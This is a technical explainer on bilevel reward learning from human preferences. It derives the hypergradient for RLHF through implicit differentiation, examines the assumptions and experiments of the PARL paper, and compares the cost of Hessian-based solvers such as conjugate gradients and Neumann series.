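# Why bilevel reward learning from human preferences is expensive, and the first-order methods that avoid the cost

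## How reward learning becomes two nested optimisation problems

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. The policy is now usually a neural network. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody can write down a formula that captures a task like clearing a table or answering a question helpfully, and an agent trained on a rough substitute tends to earn plenty of reward while doing something its designers didn't intend.

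Reward learning from human preferences replaces the reward formula with people's judgements. People compare examples of behaviour, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's output. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become the dominant way to fit large language models to what people want.

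A reward model should be judged by the policy it produces, so it makes sense to adjust the model so that the policy trained on it better matches human preferences. Gradient descent can do this, but it needs the derivative of a fully trained policy with respect to the reward it was trained on. Researchers call the resulting gradient the hypergradient. Its textbook formula contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the policy network, and much of the research on the subject looks for ways to avoid inverting that matrix.

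### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared trajectory segments. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy, and a segment is a short stretch of it. People watched two segments as video clips of one to two seconds and marked the better one, taking three to five seconds per answer. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or incomparable, which removed the pair from the data.

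Learning from such votes requires some link between rewards and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Add up the reward model's predictions over each segment to get two totals, R₁ and R₂. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Since only the difference counts, comparisons leave the zero point of the reward open, and Christiano and colleagues simply rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

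The reward model's loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice, summed over all comparisons. Minimising it is ordinary supervised learning, like training an image classifier.

The 2017 system ran three processes in parallel: the policy acted in its environment and trained on the predicted reward, people compared pairs of segments from the policy's behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the same cycle as four repeated phases: trajectory collection, preference elicitation, reward inference and policy optimisation. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explains that N stored segments make N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, far too many to label, so the standard set-up uses a fixed budget of comparisons per round.

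For language models, an extra step comes before the loop. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a pipeline in which developers first train a reference model on expert demonstrations. They then fit the reward model and train the policy on the reward model's output, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Recent pipelines repeat the last two steps, using new comparisons of text from the current policy.

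It is important to keep collecting new comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, it did badly because the policy moved on to situations that those comparisons did not cover. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

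### When the trained policy enters the loss

The reward model has weights ν and the policy has weights θ. When the set of comparisons is fixed, the cross-entropy loss depends only on ν. Later training a policy on the finished reward does not change this loss, so fitting the reward model requires only an ordinary gradient with respect to ν.

The standard loop keeps to this pattern even though it collects new data, because each round of reward-model training treats the current comparisons as fixed. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) objects that these comparisons depend on the reward ν, because the reward shapes the policy that generates the trajectories being compared. Changing ν therefore changes the data over which the loss is averaged. *PARL* proposes to include this dependence in the loss by averaging over comparisons between trajectories that the policy trained on reward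 ν would produce. The loss then depends on ν through both the reward model's predictions and the policy that generates the trajectories.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, arrive at the same formulation and show how it differs from learning on stored data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains a language model on a stored set of comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simple special case, with one decision per episode and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, Shen and colleagues' loss becomes the DPO loss, except that its comparisons come from the current policy instead of a stored set.

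Sometimes the outer loss depends on ν only through the policy. Reward shaping is the clearest example. When a task's true reward is hard to learn from, perhaps because it is zero almost everywhere, the designer looks for an artificial reward that trains a policy to do well on the true one. The outer loss is then minus the true return of the trained policy, so changing ν has no effect on the loss if the policy is held fixed.

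A problem calls for a hypergradient if the loss changes when θ changes and ν is held fixed, but leaving the hypergradient out does not always do much harm. Christiano and colleagues ignored the dependence on θ, and with 700 human comparisons they still nearly matched what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward on simulated robotics tasks. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that the omission reduces performance, but it takes experiments to settle that claim.

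### The bilevel problem and its gradient

Let J(ν, θ) be the expected return of policy θ under reward ν. Training the policy is the inner problem, and its solution depends on the reward:

θ*(ν) = the θ that maximises J(ν, θ).

The outer problem is to choose ν so as to minimise

F(ν) = f(ν, θ*(ν)),

where f measures disagreement with human preferences. A problem of this shape, with one optimisation inside another, is a bilevel problem. Part of the literature borrows the language of economics and speaks of a leader, who sets ν, and a follower, who responds with θ*. In that language, as Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, put it, the hypergradient is the gradient of the leader's objective that accounts for the change in the follower's best response.

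The chain rule splits this gradient in two:

∇F(ν) = ∇_ν f + (∇θ*) ∇_θ f.

The first part is the direct term, the effect of ν on the loss with the policy held fixed. The second is the indirect term, the effect of ν through the trained policy. Kusaka and colleagues call the corresponding part of their formula the influence term. The gradients ∇_ν f and ∇_θ f are ordinary, but ∇θ* is harder to compute. It is a matrix whose entries measure how much each policy weight would change if training were rerun with one reward weight slightly changed. There is no known formula for θ*(ν) to differentiate, because θ*(ν) is the outcome of a training run.

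Implicit differentiation gets at ∇θ* without such a formula. At the inner optimum the gradient of the return with respect to the policy weights is zero:

∇_θ J(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0.

This holds for every ν, not just the current one, so the left-hand side is constant in ν and its derivative is zero too. Differentiating it, with the chain rule again for the second argument, gives

∇²_νθ J + (∇θ*) ∇²_θθ J = 0.

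The matrix ∇²_νθ J holds the second derivatives of the return, once with respect to a reward weight and once with respect to a policy weight. It goes by the name of mixed Jacobian. The matrix ∇²_θθ J holds the second derivatives with respect to pairs of policy weights and is the Hessian. If the Hessian has an inverse, the equation yields ∇θ*, and substituting that into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

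∇F(ν) = ∇_ν f − (∇²_νθ J) (∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ ∇_θ f.

*Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming* (Ghadimi and Wang, 2018) gives this derivation for a general inner problem. The paper minimises the inner objective, whereas reinforcement learning maximises it, but the formula is the same because changing the sign of J changes the sign of both second-derivative matrices, and the two changes cancel.

The product describes how the optimal policy responds to a small change in the reward. After the change, the gradient of the return is no longer zero at the old optimum, and the mixed Jacobian measures how much it has shifted. The policy then has to move until the gradient is zero again. The flatter the return is around the optimum, the further the policy has to move, and the inverse Hessian accounts for this by dividing the shift in the gradient by the curvature.

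With d_ν reward weights and d_θ policy weights, the mixed Jacobian is d_ν by d_θ, the Hessian is d_θ by d_θ, and ∇_θ f has length d_θ, so the product has length d_ν, as a gradient for ν should. The formula requires only the end point of training, not the path to it. *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) lists this as the formula's advantage and the need to compute and invert the Hessian as its drawback. For a policy network, the Hessian has d_θ² entries.

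### Why the inner problem needs entropy

Ghadimi and Wang assume that the inner problem is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and at least some fixed positive curvature everywhere. The return of a policy does not have this shape, and Shen and colleagues warn that the implicit gradient is then not well defined. This problem arises even for a policy with only one choice to make.

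Suppose the policy picks option A with probability σ(θ) and option B otherwise. The reward model assigns a reward of ν to A and 0 to B, so the expected return is σ(θ)ν. If ν is positive, a larger θ is always better, so no finite θ is optimal. If ν is negative, a smaller θ is always better, and again no finite θ is optimal. If ν = 0, every θ is equally good. The best policy therefore jumps from always choosing B to always choosing A as ν passes zero and is constant elsewhere, so its derivative with respect to ν is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, and is useless for learning.

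The standard remedy is entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a choice with probability p it equals −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at p = 0.5. The inner problem receives a bonus of τ times the entropy, where the weight τ is the temperature:

J(ν, θ) = σ(θ)ν + τ · entropy(σ(θ)).

The derivative with respect to θ is σ(θ)(1−σ(θ))(ν − τθ). It is zero only at θ* = ν/τ, which changes smoothly with ν.

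The same thing happens in problems with many steps, where Shen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is unique whenever τ is positive. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) uses the known form of this policy, which gives each action in a state a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Here Q is the expected future return after taking that action, including the entropy bonus. In the one-step problem Q is the reward, so A has probability exp(ν/τ)/(exp(ν/τ) + 1), which is again σ(ν/τ).

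Regularisation makes the policy suboptimal for the original reward. With ν = 1 and τ = 0.5, the regularised policy picks A 88% of the time, although the optimal choice under this reward is always A. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this gap closes as τ shrinks to zero, and that the regularised policy converges to the most random of the policies that are optimal without the bonus.

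Entropy does not make the return concave either. In the two-option problem, the second derivative at θ = −2 is about 0.107, so the return is convex there. This does not affect the formula, which uses the Hessian only at the optimum. A harder problem is that even when the optimal policy is unique, a large network can usually express it with many different settings of its weights. The return is flat along the directions in weight space that leave the policy unchanged, so the Hessian has no inverse. Zeng and colleagues therefore state the formula only for when the inverse exists.

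### A worked example

The two-option policy needs only an outer loss to become a complete bilevel problem. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and let f be the cross-entropy between 0.7 and the policy's own probability of picking A:

f = −0.7 log σ(θ) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(θ)).

The loss is smallest when the policy picks A 70% of the time. This target is debatable for a real system, where one might well want the majority's choice every time, but it keeps the arithmetic short. At ν = 1 and τ = 0.5, the inner optimum is θ* = 2, and every part of the formula is a single number.

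| Quantity | Size in general | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct term, ∇_ν f | d_ν | 0 |
| Mixed Jacobian, σ(θ*)(1−σ(θ*)) | d_ν by d_θ | 0.105 |
| Hessian, −τσ(θ*)(1−σ(θ*)) | d_θ by d_θ | −0.0525 |
| Gradient of the loss in θ, σ(θ*) − 0.7 | d_θ | 0.181 |
| Hypergradient | d_ν | 0.36 |

The last line is 0 − 0.105 × (1/−0.0525) × 0.181, or about 0.36. This example, unusually, has an explicit formula for the solution, θ* = ν/τ, so we can check the result. The formula's derivative with respect to ν is 1/τ = 2, and 2 × 0.181 is also about 0.36.

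The gradient also has the correct sign: the policy picks A too often, and a positive gradient means that gradient descent lowers ν, which makes A less attractive. One step of size 1 takes ν from 1 to 0.64, and the retrained policy picks A 78% of the time. Repeated steps converge to ν ≈ 0.42, where the policy picks A 70% of the time.

The hypergradient formula assumes that inner training has reached the optimum, which in practice it never quite does. Ghadimi and Wang bound the resulting error by a constant times the distance between the current weights and the optimal ones, and the constant grows as the guaranteed curvature of the inner problem shrinks. In the example, stopping training at θ = 1.8 instead of 2 hardly changes the policy, which picks A 86% of the time instead of 88%. But the formula then returns 0.28 instead of 0.36, an error of nearly a quarter.

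The direct term in the table is zero because ν affects f only through the policy, as in reward shaping. An update that omitted the policy's response to ν would therefore leave ν at 1.

In ordinary preference learning, by contrast, the loss measures the error in the reward model's own predictions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is σ(ν), and the derivative of the cross-entropy at ν = 1 is σ(1) − 0.7, or about 0.03. This derivative is a direct term, and gradient descent using this term alone brings ν to 0.85, where the reward model correctly predicts the 70%.

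Both terms matter when the policy draws two options independently and a person compares them. At θ* = 2, only 21% of the draws pair A with B. The rest show the same option twice, and no reward model can predict those choices better than chance. Because so few comparisons carry information, the direct term shrinks to 0.0065, while the indirect term is 0.026, four times as large. The indirect term pushes ν down because a lower ν makes the policy more mixed, which produces more pairs that the reward model can predict. It still pushes ν down at ν = 0.85, where the predictions are right and the direct term is zero. A loss of this kind can therefore fall because the reward model predicts people better or because the policy produces easier comparisons.

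## PARL: using the hypergradient formula as it stands

Chakraborty and colleagues built PARL to account for how the compared trajectories depend on the reward. They describe it as, to their knowledge, the first formulation of RLHF as a bilevel problem. Their algorithm, A-PARL, computes the hypergradient directly from the implicit-differentiation formula, including the inverse Hessian.

PARL grew out of work on incentives. *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a principal who designs a reward and an agent who trains on it. In one example, the principal chooses the position of a workbench so that a robot arm, trained to carry parts to it, uses little energy. In another, a government sets tax rates and households decide how much to work and spend. The workbench problem, like reward shaping, has no direct term. The later conference paper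 extends the formula to include the direct term that preference learning has.

### An outer loss that samples from the policy

Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be two trajectories, y a person's choice between them, and ℓ the cross-entropy of the Bradley-Terry prediction for that choice. PARL's outer loss is

f(ν, θ) = E[ℓ(ν; ξ₁, ξ₂, y)], where ξ₁ and ξ₂ both come from policy θ.

Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood, which is the outer loss with its sign changed. In the usual stochastic bilevel problem, the outer loss uses data from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution changes with θ, so we have to differentiate it as well.

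The tool for this is the log-derivative identity, ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the gradient of an average into another average that samples can estimate. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, of each action and of each move the environment makes in response. Only the action probabilities depend on θ. The gradient of the trajectory's log-probability is therefore a sum over its steps,

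S(ξ) = Σ_h ∇_θ log π_θ(a_h | s_h),

which statisticians call the score. Nobody needs a model of the environment to compute it. The hypergradient becomes

∇F(ν) = E[∇_ν ℓ] + (∇θ*) E[ℓ · (S(ξ₁) + S(ξ₂))].

The first average, the reward-fitting term, is the ordinary gradient of preference learning, taken on fresh comparisons from the current policy. The rest accounts for the shift in the data, and gradient descent on it makes the policy less likely to produce pairs on which the reward model does badly.

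The two-option policy at ν = 1 and θ* = 2 produces only three kinds of pair, so the average in the data-shift term is easy to compute by hand. The score is 0.119 for A and −0.881 for B.

| Pair | Probability | Sum of scores | Expected loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.776 | 0.238 | 0.693 | 0.128 |
| A and B, in either order | 0.210 | −0.762 | 0.613 | −0.098 |
| B and B | 0.014 | −1.762 | 0.693 | −0.017 |

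The products add up to 0.013. Multiplying by ∇θ* = 2 gives 0.026, the indirect term from the earlier calculation. The sum is small because large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, so an estimate from a few sampled pairs would be very noisy.

### The steps of A-PARL

Each round of A-PARL begins with K steps of policy-gradient training under the current reward. In every step the program samples N trajectories and estimates

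∇_θ J = E[Σ_h γ^h r_ν(s_h, a_h) S_h],

where S_h is the sum of the scores up to step h and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is the log-derivative identity again, applied to the return.

After K steps the program needs the two second-derivative matrices. The mixed Jacobian is the easier one, because ν appears in the policy gradient only inside the reward:

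∇²_νθ J = E[Σ_h γ^h ∇_ν r_ν(s_h, a_h) S_hᵀ].

In the two-option example, the reward of A rises one for one with ν and the reward of B does not change. The formula therefore gives the probability of A times the score of A, 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.105 as before. The program then combines the mixed Jacobian with the inverse Hessian and the average from the data-shift term, adds the reward-fitting term, and updates ν to give the reward for the next round.

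Because K is finite, the program applies the formula before the inner problem reaches its optimum, which causes the same kind of error as in the worked example. There, starting from θ = 0 with steps of size 4, the hypergradient is 0.27 after five inner steps and 0.33 after ten, while the exact value is 0.36.

### Differentiating the return twice

The Hessian takes a second application of the log-derivative identity. Write the expected return as a sum over trajectories of p(ξ)R(ξ), where R is the discounted total reward. The first derivative is the sum of p(ξ)S(ξ)R(ξ). Both p and S depend on θ, so the product rule now produces two parts:

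∇²_θθ J = E[R(ξ) (S(ξ)S(ξ)ᵀ + Σ_h ∇²_θ log π_θ(a_h | s_h))].

The first part is the outer product of the score S with itself, a matrix of the products of all pairs of entries in S. It comes from differentiating the trajectory's probability a second time. The second part contains the second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. As in the policy gradient, matching each reward with only the actions taken at or before its step reduces the noise without changing the expectation.

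The Hessian in equation 16 of PARL includes the second derivatives of log π but no outer product. The 2023 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues has the same form, apart from the range of one sum. The preprint of PARL, last revised on 30 April 2024, has the same equation 16.

If every trajectory earned the same total reward, changing the policy could not change the return, so the Hessian must be zero. The full expression gives zero in this case because the outer product and the second derivatives cancel. Without the outer product, the second derivatives remain, so adding a constant to all rewards changes the result. Human comparisons do not determine this constant when the trajectories have equal length.

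In the two-option example at θ = 2, the second derivatives of log π contribute −0.0925 to the curvature of the return and the outer product contributes 0.0125, for a total of −0.0800. The entropy bonus adds 0.0275, which gives the Hessian of −0.0525 from the worked example. Leaving out the outer product changes the Hessian to −0.0650 and lowers the hypergradient from 0.36 to 0.29. Raising the rewards of A and B by 1 each affects neither the policy nor any comparison between the options. The correct hypergradient is still 0.36, but the version without the outer product drops to 0.11.

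### Softmax policies have no inverse Hessian

The formula also needs the Hessian to be invertible. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the inner problem has a unique solution and, in their Assumption 4, that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some fixed distance from zero. Each eigenvalue measures the curvature in one direction of weight space, so this assumption rules out flat directions. According to the paper, softmax policies meet it under a standard condition on the features.

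The simplest softmax policy keeps a table with one number, called a logit, for each action in each state, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their logits. Adding the same constant c to all the logits of one state multiplies all the exponentials by e^c, which leaves the probabilities as they were. The return is therefore constant along this direction, and so is its gradient. If u is the vector with a 1 for each logit of the state and a 0 everywhere else, then

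∇_θ J(ν, θ + cu) = ∇_θ J(ν, θ) for every c.

Differentiating with respect to c gives (∇²_θθ J)u = 0. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for every state in the table, so it has no inverse. The optimum is also not unique, because shifting the logits of an optimal policy gives another optimal policy.

The worked example escaped this problem because it had a single weight, the difference between the logits of A and B. With a separate logit for each option, the Hessian at the optimum is

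−0.0525 × [1, −1; −1, 1],

with eigenvalues 0 and −0.105. Entropy regularisation does not help, because the entropy depends on the same unchanged probabilities.

To defend the assumption, Chakraborty and colleagues consider a policy whose logits are weighted sums of features of the state and action, and reduce the question to whether a matrix built from products of the features, φφᵀ, is invertible. But their own expression for the second derivatives of log π subtracts the average feature vector first, so it equals minus the covariance matrix of the features. The condition on φφᵀ is therefore not enough for a tabular policy, where each action has its own feature. In the two-option case, the average of φφᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.88 and 0.12, which is invertible, but the covariance matrix is 0.105 × [1, −1; −1, 1], which is not.

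This defect is easy to repair. Fixing one logit per state at zero removes the flat direction. A pseudo-inverse also works, because it inverts the matrix only in directions where it has curvature. Neither repair loses information, since the mixed Jacobian and the gradient of the loss have no component along the flat direction. In the two-logit example, the pseudo-inverse gives 0.36 again. The repair is harder for large networks because nobody can list their flat directions in advance.

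Assumption 4 has another problem, which removing the flat directions does not solve. At a maximum of the return, the Hessian has no positive eigenvalues, and the assumption excludes eigenvalues at or near zero, so all of them must be negative. The other assumptions make the Hessian change continuously with θ, so no eigenvalue can become positive without passing through the excluded range. The return must therefore curve downwards in every direction at every θ. This is strong concavity, which Chakraborty and colleagues set out to do without. A strongly concave function also falls without limit far from its peak, but bounded rewards over a finite number of steps keep the return bounded. The assumptions can therefore hold together only in a region around the optimum.

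Such a region needs a finite optimum at its centre. PARL's inner problem has no entropy bonus, and without one the two-option example has no finite optimum. PARL also assumes the PL condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall in return. The example fails this condition too. At ν = 1, the ratio of the squared gradient to the shortfall is about 0.09 at θ = 2 and 0.002 at θ = 6, and it keeps falling towards zero as θ grows.

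### What the convergence theorem counts

Under these assumptions, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that

(1/T) Σ_t ‖∇F(ν_t)‖² ≤ C/T,

where T is the number of reward updates and C collects the constants of the problem. To bring the average squared norm of the hypergradient below ε, the algorithm needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε. A small hypergradient means that the reward is close to a stationary point, which need not be the best reward available.

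The most original part of the proof deals with stopping the inner training early. The second-derivative matrices are then evaluated at the wrong point, which is a familiar error in bilevel optimisation, but in PARL the trajectories also come from the wrong policy. Chakraborty and colleagues bound the gap between the trajectory distributions of the current and optimal policies by a constant times the trajectory length times the distance between the two policies' weights. Under the PL condition, that distance shrinks geometrically as K grows.

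The theorem's statement leaves out K, the number of policy-gradient steps before each reward update, but the proof starts K at one and increases it by one with every update. T reward updates therefore need T(T+1)/2 policy-gradient steps. A hundred updates take 5,050 steps, and reaching accuracy ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², not 1/ε. Because the inner error shrinks geometrically, K could instead be proportional to log T with the same rate.

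Chakraborty and colleagues call their result a sample complexity bound and describe T as the number of episodes, but their analysis involves no sampling. In Remark 2, they explain that the gradients and second-derivative matrices are averages over unknown distributions, which a real program can only estimate, so they assume oracles that supply the exact values. They expect standard techniques from stochastic optimisation to extend the result to estimates.

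The inverse is one obstacle to that extension, because the average of the inverses of noisy estimates is not the inverse of their average. Suppose the estimated Hessian in the worked example is −0.0325 half the time and −0.0725 the other half. Its average is the correct −0.0525, but the resulting hypergradients average 0.42 instead of 0.36. Removing this bias requires better Hessian estimates in each round, not more rounds.

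The effect of the missing outer product on the theorem also depends on what the oracle is assumed to supply. The proof takes its bounds on the Hessian from equation 16. If the oracle supplies the true Hessian, the bounds need an extra term, but the assumptions already limit the size and smoothness of the scores, so the rate in T stays the same, with larger constants. If the oracle instead supplied equation 16 as printed, the algorithm would follow a vector that is not the hypergradient.

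### The robot experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots. They show learning curves for three tasks: making a two-legged walker move forward in the DeepMind Control Suite, and opening a door and pressing a button with a robot arm in Meta-World. An appendix also describes a running task, Cheetah. The preferences came from simulated teachers, which are programs that choose between trajectories using the true reward. To make the teachers more like people, their choices include some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes. The researchers measured success by the true return, averaged over five random seeds.

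PARL compared A-PARL with PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel that relabels stored experience and pre-trains the agent without supervision. Another baseline added SURF, which supplements the teacher's answers with pseudo-labels and altered copies of the data. Both methods fit the reward model without accounting for its effect on the policy's future trajectories. An agent trained on the true reward was the upper reference.

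A-PARL came close to this reference sooner than the baselines did. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it used up to 63% fewer samples, though they do not specify the task or level of return for that figure. They also examined the agent's behaviour to check that it was not exploiting flaws in the learned reward. After half a million steps in the door task, the A-PARL agent opened the door, while the PEBBLE agent got stuck.

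What the A-PARL program computed is less clear. In an appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues write that they used TorchOpt, or BOML in TensorFlow, both libraries for differentiating through an inner training process. They also used "first-order approximate algorithms" to perform and replicate the experiments, because these made the computation more tractable, but they do not specify the approximation or which runs used it. The program seems unlikely to have computed an explicit Hessian. The networks for the Control Suite had 1,024 units per layer, so the weights between two such layers number about a million, and the Hessian for those weights alone would have about a trillion entries.

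The inner training also differed from the theory. The appendix lists settings for soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes an entropy bonus and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of actions. The algorithm in the theory has no entropy bonus or critic, and it estimates its gradients from the rewards of whole trajectories. The robots' actions are also continuous, so a table of logits could not represent their policies.

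The results therefore don't show whether the exact formula is worth the computation it requires, or whether equation 16 is accurate enough in practice. They do bear on whether the indirect term is worth including in some form. PEBBLE leaves it out, and Chakraborty and colleagues gave all the methods the same learning rate, optimiser and similar settings. If the programs matched in everything else, the indirect term, or an approximation to it, would explain the advantage. Running A-PARL without that term would be a cleaner test, but Chakraborty and colleagues do not report one. The comparison with SURF is weaker evidence, because they deliberately limited SURF's use of pseudo-labels and altered data, and they acknowledge that its performance varies a great deal with both.

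## What one hypergradient costs as the policy network grows

In the worked example the Hessian was a single number, but for one pair of layers in the PARL experiments it would have had about a trillion entries. A program that built the matrices in the hypergradient formula would run out of memory long before the policy network reached the size of a language model. It doesn't have to build them, because the formula uses only their products with vectors, and computing one such product takes little more work than computing an ordinary gradient. The calculation still needs many products, and how many depends on the shape of the return around its optimum. In reinforcement learning, each product also has to be estimated from sampled trajectories, and the calculation can't start until the policy has finished training.

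### Building the matrices

A dense Hessian has d_θ² entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of d_θ³ operations (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026, *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*). The table assumes 4 bytes per number and a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Policy weights | One vector | Dense Hessian | Operations to invert | Time to invert |
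|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 40 KB | 400 MB | 10¹² | 1 millisecond |
| 10⁶ | 4 MB | 4 TB | 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes |
| 10⁹ | 4 GB | 4 exabytes | 10²⁷ | 32,000 years |

The Hessian is symmetric, so half of it would be enough, but half of 4 exabytes is no more practical.

The mixed Jacobian has d_ν × d_θ entries. If the reward has one adjustable weight, the Jacobian is a single vector. If the reward model is as large as the policy, as it often is for language models, the mixed Jacobian takes as much memory as the Hessian.

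The order of multiplication makes a large difference here. The indirect term is the product of the mixed Jacobian, the inverse Hessian and the vector ∇_θ f. Working from the left, a program would first compute ∇θ*, the full matrix of responses, which means solving a separate linear system for every reward weight. Working from the right, it solves only one system,

(∇²_θθ J) v = ∇_θ f,

and then computes

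∇F(ν) = ∇_ν f − (∇²_νθ J) v.

In the worked example, v is 0.181/(−0.0525), or about −3.44. Multiplying by the mixed Jacobian of 0.105 and changing the sign gives 0.36, as before.

The last product doesn't require the mixed Jacobian either. With v held constant,

(∇²_νθ J) v = ∇_ν (∇_θ J · v),

which is the gradient of a single number with respect to the reward weights. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this means for sampled trajectories. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from expert demonstrations, and their version leads to the same kind of formula.) For each step h of a trajectory, the program computes the number b_h = S_h · v, where S_h is again the sum of the scores up to that step. It then multiplies each discounted reward by its b_h, adds up the results and differentiates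 the sum with respect to ν. The number b_h measures how quickly the log-probability of the actions so far would change if the policy weights moved along v. The whole calculation is ordinary training of the reward model with unusual weights on the rewards.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

The linear system still contains the Hessian, but iterative solvers only ever multiply it by vectors. A Hessian-vector product follows from the same trick as before:

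(∇²_θθ J) v = ∇_θ (∇_θ J · v), with v held constant.

*FOSSIL* (2025) proves the identity by noting that both sides are the derivative of the gradient in the direction v, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v.

Double backpropagation turns the identity into a program:

1. Run the network forwards and backpropagate once to get the gradient ∇_θ J, keeping a record of every operation in the backward pass.
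2. Multiply the gradient by v, entry by entry, and add up the results to get one number.
3. Backpropagate from that number through the recorded operations. The output is the Hessian-vector product.

The result is a vector of length d_θ, and computing it takes a small fixed multiple of the work for one gradient, however many weights the network has. Storing the record from step 1 takes extra memory. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) attributes the method's memory overhead to this record, and *BROS* (2026) treats memory as the bottleneck of bilevel methods when the inner problem is large.

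Step 3 can also run forwards, carrying along the derivative in the direction v while the program computes the gradient. *AlignedHPO* (2026), which tunes the settings of a loss function during training, compares this with double backpropagation on a second-derivative product of this kind. The forward version took 81 milliseconds and 1,703 MiB of additional GPU memory, while double backpropagation took 162 milliseconds and 2,061 MiB for the same result.

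Reinforcement learning programs usually compute the policy gradient by differentiating a surrogate, the average over a batch of sampled trajectories of the log-probability times the return. Differentiating the surrogate twice gives an incomplete Hessian, because it treats the batch as fixed, although a change in θ would also change which trajectories are sampled. The result includes the second derivatives of log π but omits the outer product of the scores, SSᵀ, which PARL's equation 16 also leaves out. Adding the missing term takes little compute, because SSᵀv is the vector S multiplied by the number S · v.

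### How many products a solver needs

Two standard methods solve the linear system using only Hessian-vector products. Both assume the matrix is positive definite, so that all its eigenvalues are positive. At a strict maximum of the return, the Hessian's eigenvalues are all negative, so the program negates both sides of the equation. Below, H is the negated Hessian.

The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess, such as zero or the solution from the previous round, and computes the residual, the amount by which the guess fails to satisfy the equation. It then moves the guess along the residual by the distance that most reduces the error. Each later step moves in a direction that combines the new residual with the previous direction, so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Every step takes one Hessian-vector product.

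The Neumann series generalises the geometric series. For a positive number h and a small enough step size η,

1/h = η (1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …).

The same holds with the matrix H in place of h. The program starts with r = ∇_θ f, repeatedly replaces r by r − ηHr, adds up all the values of r and multiplies the sum by η. Each additional term takes one Hessian-vector product. In the worked example with η = 4, the step size used earlier for inner training, five terms give a hypergradient of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.36, and getting within 1% takes about 20 terms.

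The speed of both methods depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of H to the smallest. κ is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley. With η set to one over the largest eigenvalue, each further Neumann term multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/κ. For conjugate gradients, the error bound that *A Framework for Bilevel Optimization on Riemannian Manifolds* (2024) uses in its convergence proof is multiplied by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) at each step. These bounds give the following numbers of products for an error of at most 1% in v:

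| Condition number κ | Conjugate gradients | Neumann series |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 46,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,100 | 4.6 million |

Conjugate gradients need a number of products roughly proportional to √κ, and the Neumann series needs a number proportional to κ. If one product takes as much computation as three gradients, then at κ = 10,000 one reward update with conjugate gradients can take as much computation as 1,500 gradients. For a policy with a billion weights, conjugate gradients store about four vectors of 4 GB each in addition to what backpropagation needs, compared with 4 exabytes for the dense matrix. Both methods therefore avoid quadratic growth in the number of weights, but the computation they need grows with κ.

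The numbers in the table are worst cases. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients finish in at most as many steps as H has distinct eigenvalues, and they converge quickly when most eigenvalues lie in a few clusters. Almost flat directions add the most steps, but exactly flat ones, such as the one that shifts all the logits of a state, cause no problem as long as ∇_θ f has no component along them.

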